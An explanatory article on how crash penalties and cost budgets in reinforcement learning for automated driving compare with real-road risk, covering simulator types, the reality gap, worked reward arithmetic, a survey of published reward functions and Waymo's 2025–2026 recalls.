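# Crash penalties and safety constraints in driving simulation, and how well they carry over to real roads

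## How driving policies are trained and tested in simulation

A driving policy is the learned rule that turns what an automated car observes (camera images, the positions of nearby vehicles, its own speed) into driving actions such as steering and braking. Developers increasingly train and test these policies in simulators, which are computer programs that model the road, the traffic and the car. Some developers subtract an amount, called the crash penalty, from the policy's training score when it crashes. Others keep a separate tally of unsafe events, called a cost, and train the policy to keep it under a limit. Either number can be too low or too high for the danger the same event would pose on a real road. If it is too high, the car drives more timidly than it needs to.

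Developers use simulation because real crashes are rare and harmful. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, note that a fleet would need hundreds of millions of kilometres of road testing to demonstrate a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers. Changing the software can require new evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. Simulation lets developers repeat a hazard many times, on many computers at once, without endangering anyone.

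Training takes even more driving than testing does. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies that they eventually want to run on a real car in Tartu, Estonia. One of their models trained on 630 years of simulated driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads and billions of miles in simulation.

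### Kinds of simulator

The oldest approach uses a video game engine. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, runs on the Unreal Engine. Artists and programmers build a town, and the software computes what a camera or a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) would record there. Developers can put any hazard in the car's path. *CLEAR* (2026), which applies large-scale training in CARLA, describes two of the simulator's standard tests. Bench2Drive has 220 routes averaging 150 metres, each with its own safety-critical situation, and longest6 v2 has 36 routes of one to two kilometres, each with between 5 and 21 pre-crash situations. Hazards are much less frequent on an ordinary commute, so the crash rate per kilometre on these routes is not an estimate of the rate on real roads.

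A second family of simulators omits detailed graphics, which are slow to compute, and replays recorded traffic as moving boxes on a map, with the policy in place of one of the recorded cars. PufferDrive 2.0, which Emerge Lab (2025) at New York University released in December 2025, trains policies on 10,000 recorded Waymo scenarios at 300,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) used PufferDrive both with the policy driving every vehicle and with the policy driving one car while the rest followed their recorded paths. Replay can distort crash counts because the recorded cars don't react to the policy. If the policy brakes earlier than the original driver did, the replayed car behind may hit it, where a real driver would have slowed down. Replay can also undercount crashes, when a replayed car gives way to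 a manoeuvre that the policy never signalled.

Neural reconstruction also starts from a recorded drive, but it adds camera images. Software fits a three-dimensional model to the drive's camera and lidar logs, then renders the scene from positions the recording car never occupied. The chip maker NVIDIA ships its open-source simulator AlpaSim with roughly 900 such scenes of 20 seconds each. AlpaSim runs the driver, renderer, traffic, vehicle controller and physics as separate programs that a laboratory can replace. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an existing driver-assistance system, to drive in these scenes, again with the other road users repeating their recorded movements. Reconstruction works less well far from the original route because, as Waymo points out, the images break down where the recording car gathered no observations.

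A learned world model is a neural network that generates the next sensor readings from the previous ones and the car's latest action, so it is not limited to the bounds of an explicit scene. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general video-world generator from Google DeepMind, and uses it to simulate events its fleet would almost never record, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. *X-World 1.6* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, generates seven synchronised camera views and is used for both testing and training. It can run for more than 30 seconds, but it may not accurately restore what was hidden during a long occlusion. This is a problem for counting crashes, because a cyclist hidden behind a lorry should reappear.

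The categories are merging. CARLA can now render neural reconstructions of real scenes and restyle its own images from a text prompt (MattRoweEAIF, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*, 2025).

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded observations and proposes a path, which the tester compares with what the human driver did. The car never follows the proposed path, so if the policy steers slightly too far left, the next recorded frame still shows the view from the middle of the lane and the error stays small. In closed-loop simulation, the car follows the policy's path, so the policy's actions change what it observes next. After the same steering error, the next frame starts from the wrong position. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such deviations can build up until the car leaves the drivable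 area.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank policies very differently. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used published results for seven planners to compare their open-loop distance from the human path with their closed-loop driving score in CARLA. The rank correlation was −0.36, which is indistinguishable from zero with only seven planners. UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-worst driving score.

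Newer open-loop tests agree better with closed-loop results. NAVSIM checks a four-second plan against replayed traffic for collisions, road departures and progress, and its ranking of eight planners correlated at 0.90 with the closed-loop ranking. Eight results from several papers are weak evidence, though, and there were exceptions. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came third in NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, because the closed-loop test penalises slow driving. That may be right, but they also say that the scoring protocol used for these results counts slow driving in a separate score, not the main one. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of highway work zones, states the problem more clearly: when a test replays a log, the recording fixes how far the car gets, so the test cannot show a trade-off between safety and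 progress.

### The reality gap and its parts

Closed-loop simulation is still simulation. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and what happens in the matching real situation, and it can hide real failures or produce failures that the real car does not have. Lambertenghi and colleagues break an experimental set-up into six parts, any of which can be real or simulated:

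- the scenario, meaning the road and conditions such as weather
- other road users and their behaviour
- perception, the sensors and the observations they supply
- localization, the estimate of where the car is and how it is moving
- actuation, the response of steering, brakes, throttle and the vehicle's body
- the computing hardware and the driving software on it

Research has not covered these aspects of the gap equally. Of the 235 studies, 84 addressed perception alone and 21 addressed actuation alone. None addressed localization alone, although seven addressed it along with other aspects.

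A gap in actuation can arise even between two simulators. Sisask and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive, where a steering command takes effect directly, and tested them in CARLA, where the car responds in a more complicated way. Their early policies steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. They fixed this by multiplying each simulated car's steering and acceleration by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1 during training, a simple case of domain randomization (training across many versions of a simulator with randomly varied settings).

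The same six parts sort out the names that engineers give to different kinds of test. The table shows typical arrangements.

| Part | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Road test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | simulated | partly or wholly simulated | real | real |
| Other road users | simulated | simulated | virtual, sometimes alongside real ones | real |
| Perception | simulated | simulated | real sensors, virtual objects added | real |
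| Localization | simulated | real | real | real |
| Actuation | simulated | real | real | real |
| Computing | real driving software, no onboard computer | real | real | real |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing falls between software-in-the-loop and vehicle-in-the-loop testing, and runs a physical component, such as the car's control computer, on simulated inputs. Set-ups with a real vehicle can differ widely, as two systems in the review show. AD-VILS drives a physical car that uses its own localization and control computer but receives simulated sensor data about simulated traffic. Sim-on-Wheels also uses the car's real sensors and adds only virtual road users. Usage of the labels varies, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels alone are not enough to tell which parts are real. A claim that a policy passed "vehicle-in-the-loop testing" should therefore specify which parts were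 real. A test with virtual pedestrians can provide good evidence about braking distance but poor evidence about how pedestrians behave.

### One drive as a learning problem

Most end-to-end policies (single networks that turn sensor data into a planned path) first learn by imitating recorded human drivers. Developers then often refine them by reinforcement learning, in which the policy drives, receives a numerical score, and shifts towards actions that scored well. The set-up of Sisask and colleagues is one example.

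The state is everything that determines what happens next, including each vehicle's position and speed and the road's friction. The policy observes only part of the state. In this setup, it observes up to 63 nearby objects and 200 pieces of road within 100 metres, but not the friction. Every tenth of a second, the policy picks an action, which is a steering angle and an acceleration from a short list. The simulator then updates the state and returns a reward, which is a single number. The policy earns 0.25 for reaching the next waypoint on the route. Hitting another vehicle brings a penalty of k(1 + 0.1v), where v is the speed in metres per second and k is a coefficient between 0 and 1. Each run, called an episode, lasts 20, 30 or 40 seconds.

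This example uses k = 1 and leaves out the small rewards for things like staying in lane. A car passes waypoints at 5, 10 and 15 seconds, and at 18 seconds it hits another vehicle at 10 metres per second. The crash ends the drive and carries a penalty of 2, so the total reward is 0.75 − 2 = −1.25.

Learning algorithms usually do not add rewards up so plainly. They use the return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

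R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, which used the same simulator, set it to 0.99. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, and the crash comes 180 steps after the start, when a reward keeps only 16% of its weight. The crash therefore contributes −0.33 to the return, and the three waypoints contribute +0.30. Measured from the start of the drive, the return is about −0.03, even though the trip ends in a collision at 36 kilometres per hour. Measured from one second before impact, the same crash contributes −1.81. Discounting therefore has little effect on learning emergency braking, but it weakens the crash penalty's effect on much earlier choices, such as the speed at which to approach a junction.

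The reward also covers only what its designers specified. Sisask and colleagues penalised crossing a stop line on red, but their line spanned only the lane entering the junction. When they inspected 110 red-light violations by one of their policies in CARLA, about 16% involved the car going around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike their reward, also counts a car that crossed the line before the light turned red but had not yet fully entered the junction.

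### Cost budgets and the price of a crash

A crash penalty puts safety and progress on one scale, so enough progress can pay for a crash. The alternative is to keep two accounts. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has a reward and also a cost, for instance 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. Write R(π) for the return that a policy π earns on average over many drives, and C(π) for the cost it runs up on average, summed in the same discounted way. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition, which goes back to Eitan Altman's work of 1999:

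maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

The number d is the cost budget, the most expected cost that a policy may incur and still satisfy the constraint.

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the constraint back into a penalty. Training maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is never negative. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains that this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with λ × cost subtracted from the reward at each step. A crash penalty is thus a λ that the designer fixes in advance. In a CMDP, the designer fixes d instead, and the algorithm raises λ while the policy's cost is above d and lowers it while the cost is below d.

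As an invented example without discounting, suppose that only two policies exist. The brisk one has a return of 10 and crashes on 4% of drives. The cautious one has a return of 8 and crashes on 1%. The crash budget is 2%. When the crash penalty λ is 0, the brisk policy scores higher. It is over budget by 0.02, so the algorithm raises λ, say by 10 per round. The two policies score the same at λ ≈ 67, so the algorithm switches to the cautious policy after seven rounds, when λ reaches 70. That policy is under budget by 0.01, so the algorithm lowers λ by 5 per round and switches back to the brisk policy at 65. Training then repeats a cycle of one brisk round and two cautious rounds, with an average crash rate of exactly 2%.

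A CMDP constrains that average. The best solution in the example is a mixture that drives briskly one time in three, with a return of about 8.7, and it stays within the budget even though a third of its drives carry twice the permitted risk. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can also break a safety rule at particular steps and still keep its total under the limit. The cycling also causes practical problems. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) warns that large swings in the multiplier can make learning unstable, and a developer who happened to stop training in a brisk round would have a policy at double its risk budget.

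When a policy is trained in a simulator, C(π) is an average over simulated drives. A policy that meets a 2% budget in simulation may crash more or less often than that on a real road. The 2% also covers only the events that the simulator records as a cost.

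## What a simulated crash leaves out

When a policy crashes in training, the simulator usually ends the episode and starts another drive. If a policy crashes in 2% of a million training drives, it crashes 20,000 times, and the developer pays only for the computing.

Nobody can reset a real crash. If a car kills someone, a thousand safe trips afterwards lower its average crash rate but don't undo the death. Averages are still useful, and road planners average over deaths when they decide which junctions to rebuild. But the penalty assigned to a fatal crash has to reflect the full, permanent loss, and a developer can't find the right penalty by trial and error in traffic. If a penalty is too small in simulation, the developer can raise it and train again, whereas on the road someone may have to get hurt before the developer discovers the mistake.

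The person hurt in a crash is often not a passenger. Passengers choose the ride and benefit from it, but pedestrians, cyclists and road workers have not agreed to the risk. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and two federal agencies opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A typical reward function gives the policy a higher score for making progress, which benefits the passenger and the operator. It counts harm to bystanders only through a penalty that the developer chooses.

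If the episode ends at the crash, the learning algorithm also assigns a value of zero to everything that would have come afterwards. The policy loses the rewards from the rest of the drive, but the size of that loss depends on how much time was left in the episode. With the rewards that Sisask and colleagues used, a car that would have passed three more waypoints loses 0.75 by crashing, while a car that has an identical collision in the last second may lose nothing.

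The severity of a real crash can depend on what happens just after the impact. The car behind may hit the wreck, or the car that crashed may drive on with someone underneath it. A policy gets no practice at handling these situations if its training drives always end at first contact. Running the simulation past that point would not help much if it represents cars as boxes on a map, because it would not model damage or trapped people.

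### Rate times harm

How dangerous a type of event is depends on how often it happens and how much harm it does. Number the types of event i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, for instance striking a pedestrian or scraping a parked car. Then

real risk = Σ pᵢhᵢ

risk in the training score = Σ qᵢkᵢ

Here pᵢ is how often event i happens on real roads, say per million kilometres, and hᵢ is the average harm it does. In the second line, qᵢ is how often the event happens in the simulator and kᵢ is its penalty. Penalties are measured in points of reward and harm in injuries or money, so comparing the two lines requires an exchange rate, such as how much progress a policy should give up to prevent a broken leg. Once a developer has set that rate, every penalty implies an assumed amount of harm.

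Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is only one type of crash. In the simulator it happens once per million kilometres, and the penalty assumes a harm of 1 unit. On real roads it happens four times per million kilometres, and the average harm is 10 units. The training score includes a risk of 1 × 1 = 1, while the real risk is 4 × 10 = 40. The two errors multiply, so the score understates the risk by a factor of 40. Correcting only the penalty would still leave the risk understated by a factor of four.

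This matters only if it changes what the policy does. The brisk policy from the earlier example has a return of 10 and crashes on 4% of drives, while the cautious one has a return of 8 and crashes on 1%. With a crash penalty of 20, the brisk policy scores 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 and the cautious one 8 − 0.2 = 7.8, so training favours the brisk one. With the same two errors as before, the real crash rates are 16% and 4% and the harm of a crash is 200 points. The brisk policy is then worth 10 − 32 = −22 and the cautious one 8 − 8 = 0, so training has picked the wrong policy. If the penalty had been 100, training would have picked the cautious policy, by 7 to 6, and the remaining error would not have affected the choice.

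The training score can also overstate the risk, by a factor of eight if real crashes happen a quarter as often as simulated ones and do half the assumed harm. The policy may then wait at junctions for longer gaps than it needs. The two errors can also cancel, as when a simulator produces ten times too many crashes but penalizes each one at a tenth of the right amount. The total is then right only by luck, and it may be wrong for the next policy, which can crash in different ways.

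### Harms with no entry in the account

Some harmful events have no penalty, so kᵢ is zero and the product qᵢkᵢ is zero however often they happen. A developer can't correct this error by scaling, as they could with a rate or penalty that is too low. A developer who suspects that the simulator underestimates risk may add a safety margin by training to a stricter limit than the real requirement. But requiring forty times fewer collisions may do nothing to prevent an event that has no penalty. It can even make matters worse if the policy avoids a penalized hazard by steering into an unpenalized one.

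Waymo's 2026 recalls over freeway construction zones show how danger can arise without a collision. Waymo listed 13 events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Six took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

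Waymo said the system had failed to recognise the construction zone, was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall. Its original filing to NHTSA, dated 17 June, listed 3,871 affected vehicles, which were the cars with its fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June, and all the driverless cars had the software by 29 June. None of the 13 events caused a collision or an injury, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

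Waymo counted eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to the new recall filing cited by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The recall, filed on 19 November, covered 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. There were again no collisions or injuries. As of 30 November Waymo had no final remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

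California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. The department cited three cars that entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and a car in San Francisco the next day that tried to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that, according to the department, this had continued despite earlier corrective actions. The ban will stand until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

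A penalty that counts only collisions would be zero for all 24 events in Waymo's two recalls. But 24 events without a collision are weak evidence that such events are safe. If each entry independently had a 12% chance of ending in a collision, 24 entries in a row would still be collision-free about one time in twenty, since 0.88²⁴ ≈ 0.05. The real evidence is even weaker because several of the entries took place on the same day in the same area. California's regulator instead looked at who was in the zone and what a car could have done to them. In the rate-times-harm account, that amounts to giving each entry its own expected harm. If a car would strike a worker in one entry out of 200, and striking a worker does 1,000 units of harm, then every entry carries an expected harm of 5 units, including the 199 in which no worker is struck.

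Waymo's June and July filings do not mention simulation or training, so they are not evidence that a simulator caused the fault. But a missing or underweighted term in a reward function could produce the behaviour described in the "prioritizing" explanation. If the function penalises closeness to a stopped lorry but not driving between cones, the best-scoring route may go between the cones. Priorities an engineer wrote by hand could have the same effect.

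Other recalls concern dangerous driving in which the car may hit nothing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (May 2026), Waymo disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop when they detected a lane that could be too flooded to cross, which risks loss of control. An earlier recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, involved school buses. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 8 kilometres per hour for a school bus, then went ahead before the bus had retracted its stop arm, which tells traffic to wait while children may be crossing. Under a penalty for collisions alone, this manoeuvre would count as both faultless and quick.

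The obvious solution is to add the missing penalties for driving in a closed lane, passing a school bus's stop arm and entering deep water. Somebody has to think of each one, and the simulator has to contain the cones, the bus or the water. Each penalty also has to cover the dangerous behaviour it is meant to prevent. Sisask and colleagues penalised running red lights, but some of their cars still went around the stop line through the oncoming lane. School buses also remained a problem for Waymo after its software fix. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had failed, and that most of the violations in question came after Waymo said it had deployed it.

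A rule can also be too broad. An officer may wave traffic through a closed lane, or the safest way around a stopped lorry may be between two cones. A car that treats every cone as a wall may stop in moving traffic and risk being hit from behind. Following an officer's directions can be dangerous too. Waymo's other November recall came after a collision in which one of its cars had obeyed an officer who was then briefly blocked from view.

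Keeping the cars off freeways prevents them from entering closed freeway lanes, but it also removes a useful service. People who would have taken those rides may travel by slower streets or with a human driver instead. Waymo maintains that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. To the extent that this is true of freeways, the ban also exposes some people to more risk. An account of robotaxi incidents leaves out that risk, just as a collision count leaves out the danger to construction workers.

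### Grading how bad a crash is

Even when a simulator records an event, it may record little about it. The simplest signal is a collision flag, which is 1 if the car touched something and 0 if it did not. A penalty based only on this flag is the same for brushing a parked car's mirror as for hitting a pedestrian at 60 kilometres per hour.

The penalty that Sisask and colleagues use for hitting another vehicle, k(1 + 0.1v), is a step beyond this, because it rises with speed. It does not rise very steeply. With k = 1, a collision at 30 kilometres per hour (8.3 metres per second) costs 1.8 and one at 60 costs 2.7, about one and a half times as much. The risk of serious injury can grow much faster than that. Researchers describe it with an injury-risk function, a curve fitted to records of real crashes that gives the chance of a certain injury at a given speed. Many of these curves have a logistic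 shape, for example

P(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(7 − 0.1v))

where v is in kilometres per hour. The numbers 7 and 0.1 are invented here. With them, the chance of serious injury is 1.8% at 30 kilometres per hour and 27% at 60, a fifteenfold increase. A policy that trains on the flatter penalty has too little reason to slow down in places where it might hit somebody.

To turn the curve into a measure of harm, a developer multiplies the chance of each level of injury by a cost for that level and adds up the results. Transport agencies publish such costs to help decide whether road improvements are worth the money. The costs depend on contestable judgements about how much money a life or a lost limb is worth. Using a flag also involves a judgement, because it treats every collision as equally bad, which is less plausible than any agency's published costs.

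Severity also depends on where one measures it. When two bodies collide and move on together, conservation of momentum fixes how much the speed of each one changes. If A runs into B, which is standing still, at speed v, then

change in A's speed = v × m_B / (m_A + m_B)

where m_A and m_B are the two masses. A 1,500-kilogram car that runs into an identical parked car at 60 kilometres per hour loses 30, and the parked car gains 30. If the same car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 57 kilometres per hour and the car's by about 3. Real pedestrian impacts are messier than this, but the imbalance is real. A simulator that graded crashes by the jolt to the car's own occupants would score the pedestrian's death as a parking knock. The grading has to include the people outside the car.

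Grading crashes by severity can also change which of two policies looks safer. In the invented example below, a scrape does 1 unit of harm, striking a pedestrian does 1,000, and each row covers the same distance.

| | Scrapes | Pedestrians struck | All collisions | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A in simulation | 90 | 1 | 91 | 1,090 |
| Policy A on the road | 30 | 2 | 32 | 2,030 |
| Policy B in simulation | 60 | 5 | 65 | 5,060 |

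The simulator shows nearly three times as many collisions for policy A as the road does, but it is too optimistic about the policy's harm by almost half. A developer who had only the collision flag would prefer policy B because it has 26 fewer collisions than A in simulation, although it does more than four times the harm. Raising the penalty for every collision would not help, because it would increase B's advantage.

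### When a single flag is enough

There is still a reasonable case for a collision flag that ignores severity. If a policy almost never hits anything, the split between mild and severe collisions matters little, because the total harm cannot exceed the number of collisions times the worst harm one collision can do. A flag is also simple to compute and hard to dispute, whereas an injury-risk function adds its own errors. And a graded penalty penalizes gentle contact only lightly, so a policy rewarded for progress might learn to nudge its way through a queue of cars.

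The more the possible harms differ, the rarer contact has to be before the flag is safe to rely on. In the table, policy A has 91 collisions in simulation, which do 1,090 units of harm in total, and the worst collision does 1,000. A developer who knows only the number of collisions can be sure that a new policy does less harm than A if it has at most one collision over the same distance. With five collisions, the new policy could still be far worse if all five victims were pedestrians. It might well be better, but the developer can't establish that from the flag alone.

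The guarantee also requires contact to be rare on the real road, but developers have usually measured it in the simulator. If the simulator misses one kind of crash, such as those with cyclists whom the sensors lose behind a lorry, most of the remaining real collisions may be of that kind. Pushing the count close to zero can also cause crashes. If the simulator registers touching a plastic bag and touching a child as contact, a flag counts them as equally bad. A policy that must avoid both equally will brake hard for bags, which can cause a rear-end crash.

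A crash flag is least useful once a collision is unavoidable. Hitting a car at 60 kilometres per hour then brings the same penalty as hitting it at 30, so the policy gains little by braking. With discounting at 0.99 per step, braking that delays the impact by a second reduces the penalty by about 10%, but a swerve that delayed it just as long without slowing the car would have the same effect. The speed-dependent penalty of Sisask and colleagues rewards slowing down, because it is about 31% lower at 30 than at 60.

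Their formula also suggests a compromise. It combines a fixed penalty for any contact with one that grows with speed. The fixed part serves the same purpose as the flag, so even a nudge is heavily penalized. A developer could keep that part and replace the other with a steeper term that accounts for who is outside the car. The construction zone cases would still receive no penalty, since none of those cars hit anything.

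## How much crash risk a penalty accepts

If a developer multiplies every reward and penalty by ten, the ranking of policies stays the same. The size of a crash penalty therefore matters only relative to the other rewards and penalties. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) observe in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that hand-set penalties are hard to interpret for this reason.

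*Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward functions that show how misleading the size of a crash penalty can be on its own. CIRL, a policy that learned to drive in CARLA, lost 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. But every tenth of a second it also earned points equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, so at 60 km/h it made up the penalty in under a fifth of a second. The 10-point collision penalty for a policy that crossed junctions was far stricter, because the policy earned only 1 point for getting across and one crash cancelled more than ten successful crossings.

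### From a penalty to a distance

Knox and colleagues turn a penalty into a distance by comparing three drives. In the first the car stays parked, in the second it reaches its destination, and in the third it drives normally until it crashes halfway. Write G for the total reward of each drive, without discounting. Almost anyone would rank arriving above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing. If the reward function has the same ranking, some mixture of arrivals and crashes is worth exactly as much as staying parked. Let p be the share of drives that arrive:

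G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crashes)) / (G(arrives) − G(crashes))

For every crash there are p/(1 − p) successful trips, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half the route. So

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the trip

This crash rate is the indifference point, above which a policy scores worse than a parked car and below which it scores better.

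Suppose a car earns 100 points evenly over a 10-kilometre trip and loses 100 if it crashes. Staying parked scores 0, arriving scores 100, and crashing halfway scores 50 − 100 = −50. If every crash happens halfway, driving scores the same on average as staying parked when the probability of arriving is p = 50/150, or one third. One arrival and two crashes then total 100 − 50 − 50 = 0 points over 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 kilometres. With this reward function, a car that crashes once every 10 kilometres on average therefore scores as well as one that never leaves.

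When the car earns its reward evenly, the formula simplifies to the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre, here 100/10 = 10 kilometres. To require a million kilometres between crashes, the developer needs a penalty of 10 million, 100,000 times the reward for the whole trip. If the car earned its 100 points only on arrival, the penalty of 100 would give 15 kilometres instead of 10.

The indifference point does not predict how often a trained policy will crash, because training keeps reducing crashes even after the policy starts overtaking the parked car, as long as it can avoid them while sacrificing little progress. The penalty sets how much crash risk a given amount of progress justifies. Gaining 100 metres (1 point) justifies a crash risk of up to 1% with a penalty of 100, and up to one in ten million with a penalty of 10 million. A low penalty is most harmful where safety and progress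 conflict, such as when a car must choose how fast to pass a lorry that may be hiding a pedestrian.

A penalty can also be too high. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, and they cite the US Department of Transportation's 2020 value of $11.6 million for a statistical life (one death prevented through many small reductions in risk). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a kilometre of travel is worth $1 and that the average collision does $20,000 of harm, most collisions being minor. The indifference point is then 20,000 kilometres per crash. A car that crashed every 900,000 kilometres would provide $900,000 of travel for each $20,000 of harm, yet a penalty with an indifference point of a million kilometres would keep it parked.

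### The survey of earlier penalties

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from before 2022, and examined 10 of them closely. Only one of the 10 fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details. They could test nine of the 10, because a collision appeared to be impossible in the tenth.

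Seven of the nine reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined scored a guaranteed crash above staying parked. The one in the original CARLA paper gave 1 point per metre and subtracted 0.00002 for a fully damaging collision. Knox and colleagues calculated that, on a one-kilometre route, it would give 501 points for crashing halfway, 0 for staying parked and 1,003 for a successful trip.

The policy for crossing junctions was one of the two that passed. A successful crossing scored 0.8 after a small time penalty, standing still until the 20-second limit scored −1, and crashing scored −10.1. Trying to cross and standing still therefore had the same average score when the probability of success was p = 9.1/10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing was about 20 metres long, this indifference point was 0.11 kilometres per collision.

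The other was LeTS-Drive, a policy for driving through crowds, at 1.02 kilometres. (The survey's appendix prints −515.71 as the score for its crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that rises with speed. With that part included, the score is about −2,342, and this does lead to 1.02.)

Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. Under LeTS-Drive's reward function, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable. That ratio implies that the teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than the teenager's.

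Knox and colleagues call their human figures very rough bounds on what society accepts. They had to assume the length of many trips, usually one kilometre, and they left out discounting although nearly all the papers used it. One of the nine policies drove in a racing video game, and they say real-world safety standards should not apply there. They also say they don't mean to condemn the work.

The comparison with human drivers is also uneven, because the human figures cover only collisions that police recorded, while a simulator may count every touch. Measuring crashes per kilometre makes the simulated results look worse when the whole task is one dangerous junction, although one crash in every five crossings is a terrible rate however it is measured.

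How much crash risk a reward function appears to accept also depends heavily on the score for staying parked, so the same function can look reckless or impossibly strict. LeTS-Drive's parked car loses 120 points because Knox and colleagues penalize it for 120 seconds of waiting, whereas a successful trip loses only 31. If staying parked lost no points, even a perfect drive would score lower, and no crash rate would be low enough to justify driving.

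The survey also suggests why the penalties are so low. All eight research teams that explained how they designed their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. A penalty chosen this way works with a particular algorithm and amount of training, but there is no reason to expect it to match the harm a crash causes.

### Penalties in current driving policies

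The same test works on newer reward functions. Apple researchers Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues describe Gigaflow in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Gigaflow trains by self-play, meaning that one policy drives all the vehicles in the simulator. It gives each vehicle its own random weights for collisions, comfort, lane-keeping and other factors, and gives the policy those weights as input. The policy learns to drive both recklessly and cautiously, and the developer picks a setting after training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that this moves the design work from choosing the weights to choosing the range they come from.

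Two later projects follow Gigaflow's design and report their numbers. In Sisask and colleagues' strictest setting, the penalty for a crash at 50 kilometres per hour (13.9 metres per second) is 1 + 1.39 = 2.39 points. Each car has up to eight waypoints, which earn 0.25 points each and are about five seconds apart at the speed limit. At 50 kilometres per hour, a trip with all eight covers 556 metres and earns 2 points. Crashing halfway scores 1 − 2.39 = −1.39, so the indifference point is (1.39/2 + 0.5) × 556, or about 660 metres.

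*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 point for reaching the goal. Its "careful-driver" setting subtracts 3 + 0.1v for a collision, which is 4.39 at 50 kilometres per hour. Drives last up to 20 seconds, or 278 metres at that speed, and the result is about 1.4 kilometres. The goal is where the human driver in the recording ended up, so actual trip lengths vary, and a trip half as long would halve the result.

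Two other designs are simpler. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 points for completing the route, scaled down while the car breaks softer rules such as the speed limit. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the drive.

| Reward function | Parked | Arrives | Crashes halfway | Indifference point |
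|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisask and colleagues, strictest setting | 0 | 2 | −1.39 | 0.66 km |
| Rowe and colleagues, careful setting | 0 | 1 | −4.39 | 1.4 km |
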